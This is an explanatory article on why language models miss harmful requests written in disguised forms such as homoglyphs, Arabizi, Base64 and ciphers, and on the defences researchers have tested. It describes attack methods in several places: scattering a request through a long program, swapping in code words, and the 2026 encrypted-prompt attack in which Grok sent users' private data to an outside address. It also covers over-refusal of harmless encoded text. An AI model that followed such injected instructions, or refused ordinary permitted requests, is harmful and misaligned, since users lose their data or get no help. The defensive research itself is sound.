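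In 2023, Wei and colleagues suggested that defending a model might require "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A guard that can't read Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it, and a weaker guard could miss each new form that a more capable model learns to read. Parity may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most of the harm when Huang and colleagues used it to guard itself against invented codes.

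### More forms in safety training

Developers can add disguised harmful requests to the examples used in safety training. Adding requests worded in the past tense blocked nearly all past-tense jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless requests.

Training against one kind of jailbreak may do little against others. Claude v1.3 resisted nearly every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, but for each of their 32 requests, at least one of their methods got a harmful answer. Claude also refused a harmless request when they put it inside the role-play prompts, so it had partly learned to refuse the role-play format.

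Training on harmless examples in the same forms should limit that side effect. Tülu 3's training against over-refusal also helped with homoglyphs, though results were still worse than with plain text. HARC, which links a model's harm and refusal signals, helped least with requests hidden in code.

Adding more scripts to the safety data won't help much when a model doesn't decode the message, but some models read a new script well. Gemma 3 27B was the largest of the ten models Bin Safi tested. It refused 74 percent of harmful Arabizi requests but gave specific harmful content in reply to 4 percent, the highest share among the ten.

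A model may also use a different mechanism to refuse requests in a form of writing it reads well. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the refusal direction for Arabic script reversed all 17 refusals of Arabizi requests that Bin Safi tested. Removing the English refusal direction reversed only 12 of 41 refusals of leetspeak requests, which the model read much better than Arabizi. Bin Safi expects safety training across scripts to help models like this.

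### Converting the text first

Software can undo some disguises before the model receives the text. Unicode defines a standard conversion that turns the bold letters in "𝐌𝐚𝐧𝐲" into ordinary ones. A table of look-alikes can be used to replace Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble, and a filter can delete invisible characters.

These rules take little compute, but they can damage legitimate text. Russian uses the Cyrillic а, and Persian uses an invisible character to stop neighbouring letters from joining. A safer rule replaces letters only in words that mix alphabets, but no fixed table can reverse a newly invented cipher.

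A language model can do the conversion instead, as in Bin Safi's test in which models decoded a request before answering it. The benefit is easiest to judge as a share of the gap between the disguised request and the original:

share of gap closed = (refusal rate after decoding − rate before) ÷ (rate for the original − rate before)

For Gemma 3 4B on Hindi in Latin letters, the share of the gap closed is (86 − 34) ÷ (100 − 34), or 79 percent, the best result among the 15 combinations of model and rewrite. The gains on Arabizi were much smaller, at 6 to 10 percentage points on three of the five models. Arabizi has no standard spelling, so the models decoded it less accurately. Across all 15 combinations, more accurate decoding was correlated with closing a larger share of the gap (r = 0.62).

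When a model misread a harmful word in Arabizi as a harmless phrase, it answered the harmless phrase, so the rate of specific harmful content stayed between 0 and 2 percent. The method needs no retraining, but it adds a model call to each request, and an attacker could target the decoding step. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it did not test what happens when the model misreads an honest user's message. That user would presumably get an answer to the wrong question.

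Paraphrasing a prompt can also remove an appended nonsense string, but it may lose details that matter, such as the exact characters in a line of code. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that weakens the strongest attention links and leaves the text unchanged.

Developers could also split the training text into tokens in varied ways, so that *peng* and *uin* become as familiar to the model as *p* and *enguin*. Models already read oddly split words fairly well, so the varied splits would probably need to appear in the safety examples as well as in pretraining.

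A model that reads bytes instead of tokens has no token boundaries, so attackers cannot disguise a word by changing how it splits into tokens. Most other jailbreaks remain possible. Replacing a Latin e with a Cyrillic е, for example, still changes the model's input, because the usual encoding stores the Latin letter as one byte and the Cyrillic letter as two. English text also contains several times as many bytes as tokens, so such a model is slower or more expensive unless its design compensates.

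### Reasoning about the rule

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models to recall the company's written safety policies and reason about them before replying. In one example, the user encodes a request with a letter cipher, and the model decodes it in its reasoning, recognises the trick and refuses. The paper also reports that a version trained without encoded or non-English examples still resisted jailbreaks in those forms.

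That is encouraging evidence that a policy can carry over to new forms, but it only shows resistance to jailbreaks, which a model could also achieve by refusing all encoded text. Reasoning also takes extra time and computation, and it doesn't guarantee the right decision. OpenAI's first reasoning models still made wrong decisions on some past-tense requests.

A model can also stop after it has begun to answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. They trained a model on examples in which the reply starts to comply and then turns into a refusal, which made jailbreaks that rely on an agreeable opening much less effective. The method should help with disguised requests that get a plain answer, because the harm is easier to recognise in the reply than in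 the prompt. It offers less protection if the reply is disguised too.

Knowing the reason for a rule might help a model apply it to forms of a request that its training left out. The hotel clerk who learned only to refuse spoken requests would have refused the telegraph message too if the manager had explained that the rule protects guests' privacy. OpenAI wants its models to learn in a similar way. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The company wants models to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring training methods that teach them why its principles matter.

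According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm under the new Spec includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Dangerous instructions have the same consequences whether the user asked for them in English or Morse code, so a model that has learned this principle should treat both requests alike.

It is too early to say whether such training will have that effect. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report. The *Deliberative Alignment* result is the closest evidence, but it concerns reasoning about written policies, which is not quite the same as learning the reasons behind them.

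### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of guard classifiers, on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to block. An earlier version screened the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in that design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, such as a long program, and leave the model to assemble them. They could also have the model replace chemical names with innocent words, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't received the prompt.

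Such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another cut it to 49 percent. But Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this loss as a safeguard, because the most capable models lose much less accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then reads the reply alongside it as the model writes. This makes disguised requests easier to catch, because scattered pieces of a request often come together in the reply, and coded words are easier to interpret next to the prompt that introduced them.

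Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive, so the final system starts with a probe on the protected model's own activations. For each token t, the probe combines the activations from all layers, aₜ, into one score:

zₜ = W · aₜ + b

Here W and b are numbers learned in training. The system averages the scores over recent tokens. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

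final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe raises a problem of timing. The label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but the opening may be innocent. The team therefore gave each position a weight in training that depends on its averaged score z̄ₜ:

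weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ sum of exp(z̄) over all positions

If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, the third gets about 95 percent of the weight. The probe then incurs little penalty for rating an innocent opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

The team paid outside testers to look for attacks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed enough answers to more than five of the questions. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

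| System | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were as easy to break as the one before it, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they found one. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

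Strong automated attacks still got past deployed classifiers in 2026, as Zhu and colleagues found.

Refusing 0.05 percent of traffic means refusing one exchange in 2,000, which few users would notice. But that figure comes from everyday use of Claude, so it is weak evidence of how often the system blocks harmless encoded text. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of prompt guards whose developers count false alarms only on plain text.

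The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe that He and colleagues tested on ciphers makes fewer of these errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it improved detection by more than a third over strong earlier probes.

### What an outside filter cannot do

A mathematical result supports Wei and colleagues' call for parity. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filtering both prompts and replies from outside the model faces serious computational barriers. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) illustrates this with a time-lock puzzle, a message that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation. If the model has enough computation to open the message but the filter does not,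 the filter must accept or reject it without reading its contents.

In practice, simpler puzzles are enough to get past filters. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers hid requests in a substitution cipher. The filters around Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode the requests, but the models decoded them and returned the forbidden information.

The proof shows that a weaker filter always leaves gaps, but not how easily an attacker could find them in a particular product. It also covers only filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. A probe has that access, so when the model decodes a cipher, the probe can use the result without repeating the decoding. Latent Guard has the same advantage. The proof therefore doesn't rule out this approach, but it doesn't show that it is secure either.

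### When the check has to happen

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack on Grok and Gemini that hid instructions by encrypting them. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* explains that the safety checks didn't run any code, so the text they classified was unreadable. The model then decrypted the instructions in its own code execution environment. They became readable only after passing the input check, in a setting that the system trusted more than a user's message.

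The attack on Grok was a prompt injection, in which encrypted text on a web page directed the assistant to send the user's private data to an outside address. The attack on Gemini was a jailbreak that produced restricted content. Gemini also encrypted its reply, so the output filter could not read it.

Adversa told xAI, the company behind Grok, about the problem on 3 June. Grok was still leaking data in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The attack had become less successful against Gemini by then, but the researchers didn't know whether Google had changed its filters, the model or both.

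A better input filter wouldn't have solved this problem unless it could decrypt the text itself. The system needs a check wherever readable text can first appear:

| Where the meaning first becomes readable | Example | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | An ordinary request | Input filter |
| The model's activations | A cipher that the model reads without writing it out | Probe |
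| The model's written reasoning | A cipher that the model decodes before replying | Classifier that reads the reasoning |
| The output of a program or other tool | The encrypted instructions of August 2026 | Filter on tool results |
| The reply | A request scattered through a long program | Output filter or exchange classifier |
| The prompt and reply together | A reply that uses code words defined in the prompt | Exchange classifier |

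Checking every tool result takes more computation and time, but it could also catch plain instructions hidden in web pages. Other protections, such as asking the user to confirm an action, don't depend on reading the text. Grok sent the data without asking, and a confirmation step could have exposed the theft even if every text filter had failed.

### The cost of refusing all encoded text

A service could avoid much of this work by refusing anything that looks encoded. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many honest people write in the form. Imagine 10,000 messages in homoglyphs, 100 of them harmful, and apply the refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues measured:

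| Model | Harmful messages refused | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 of 100 | 9,801 of 9,900 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 |

Llama's near-blanket refusal stops eight more harmful messages than Qwen's approach, but it also stops 6,831 more harmless ones. Few honest users write whole messages in homoglyphs, so a service might accept the extra refusals, especially if the eight harmful requests concern weapons.

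The same policy would be much harder to justify for other forms. Programmers paste Base64 into bug reports, and security analysts need help with disguised attack code. Bin Safi notes that Arabic and Hindi speakers routinely write in Latin letters online. A refusal would in effect require them to change how they write.

Blanket refusal could also shut out some disabled people. A person with dyslexia may misspell many words in a message. A blind person may want a model to convert decorative Unicode letters to plain text, because some screen readers read out the full technical name of each letter.

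A service can often ask for a plain version of a message instead of refusing it. This is little trouble for an honest user who wrote in a cipher, since they can presumably decode it. It works poorly for someone writing in Zulu, who may have no other language to use. Asking also makes sense when the model can't read a message, because it has no basis for deciding whether the request is harmful.

### A test for refusals that follow meaning

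Zhang and colleagues recommend testing harmful requests and matched harmless ones in three conditions each. In the pub quiz, a harmless version of this design, the helper may still say when the quiz starts.

| Request | Plain | Template only | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: "What is the answer to the final question?" | The words as they stand | The same plain words, introduced as coded text | The same introduction, with the words in homoglyphs |
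| Permitted: "What time does the quiz start?" | The words as they stand | The same plain words, introduced as coded text | The same introduction, with the words in homoglyphs |

The template-only condition splits the loss into two parts:

gap lost = (plain gap − template gap) + (template gap − disguised gap)

For Tülu 3, the total loss on homoglyphs was 0.37. The template accounted for 0.28 of it, and the remaining 0.09 was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding more homoglyphs to the safety data might therefore do little for this model, since most of the loss comes from how it responds to the introduction.

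The test needs little new material. Zhang and colleagues point out that one existing benchmark already encodes harmless text in ten ciphers, but only to measure how well models decode it. Two widely used tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, include no encoded text.

To score refusals accurately, a tester should ask the model to decode each disguised message in a separate conversation, then count comprehension failures and repeated prompts separately from refusals. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because automatic judges can be wrong. The one that Zhang and colleagues tried flagged 61 to 70 percent of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks. Of the twelve measurement problems they list, six made models look safer than they were.

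Tests with small samples can miss real differences between models. With 100 requests per condition, Tülu 3's loss in an earlier run was 0.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.48. Running the same test again changed harm gaps by 0.01 to 0.06. For random capitals and similar changes, testers should also record how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

Developers should run the test both on the model alone and on the complete product with its filters switched on. Otherwise they could miss a filter that blocks harmless encoded text, or credit the model with refusals that came from a filter.

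At least one disguise should be new to the model, such as a code that the testers invent and explain in the prompt. A model might do well on Base64 only because its safety training included Base64, so a large harm gap in a new code would be much better evidence that its refusals depend on what the request asks for.
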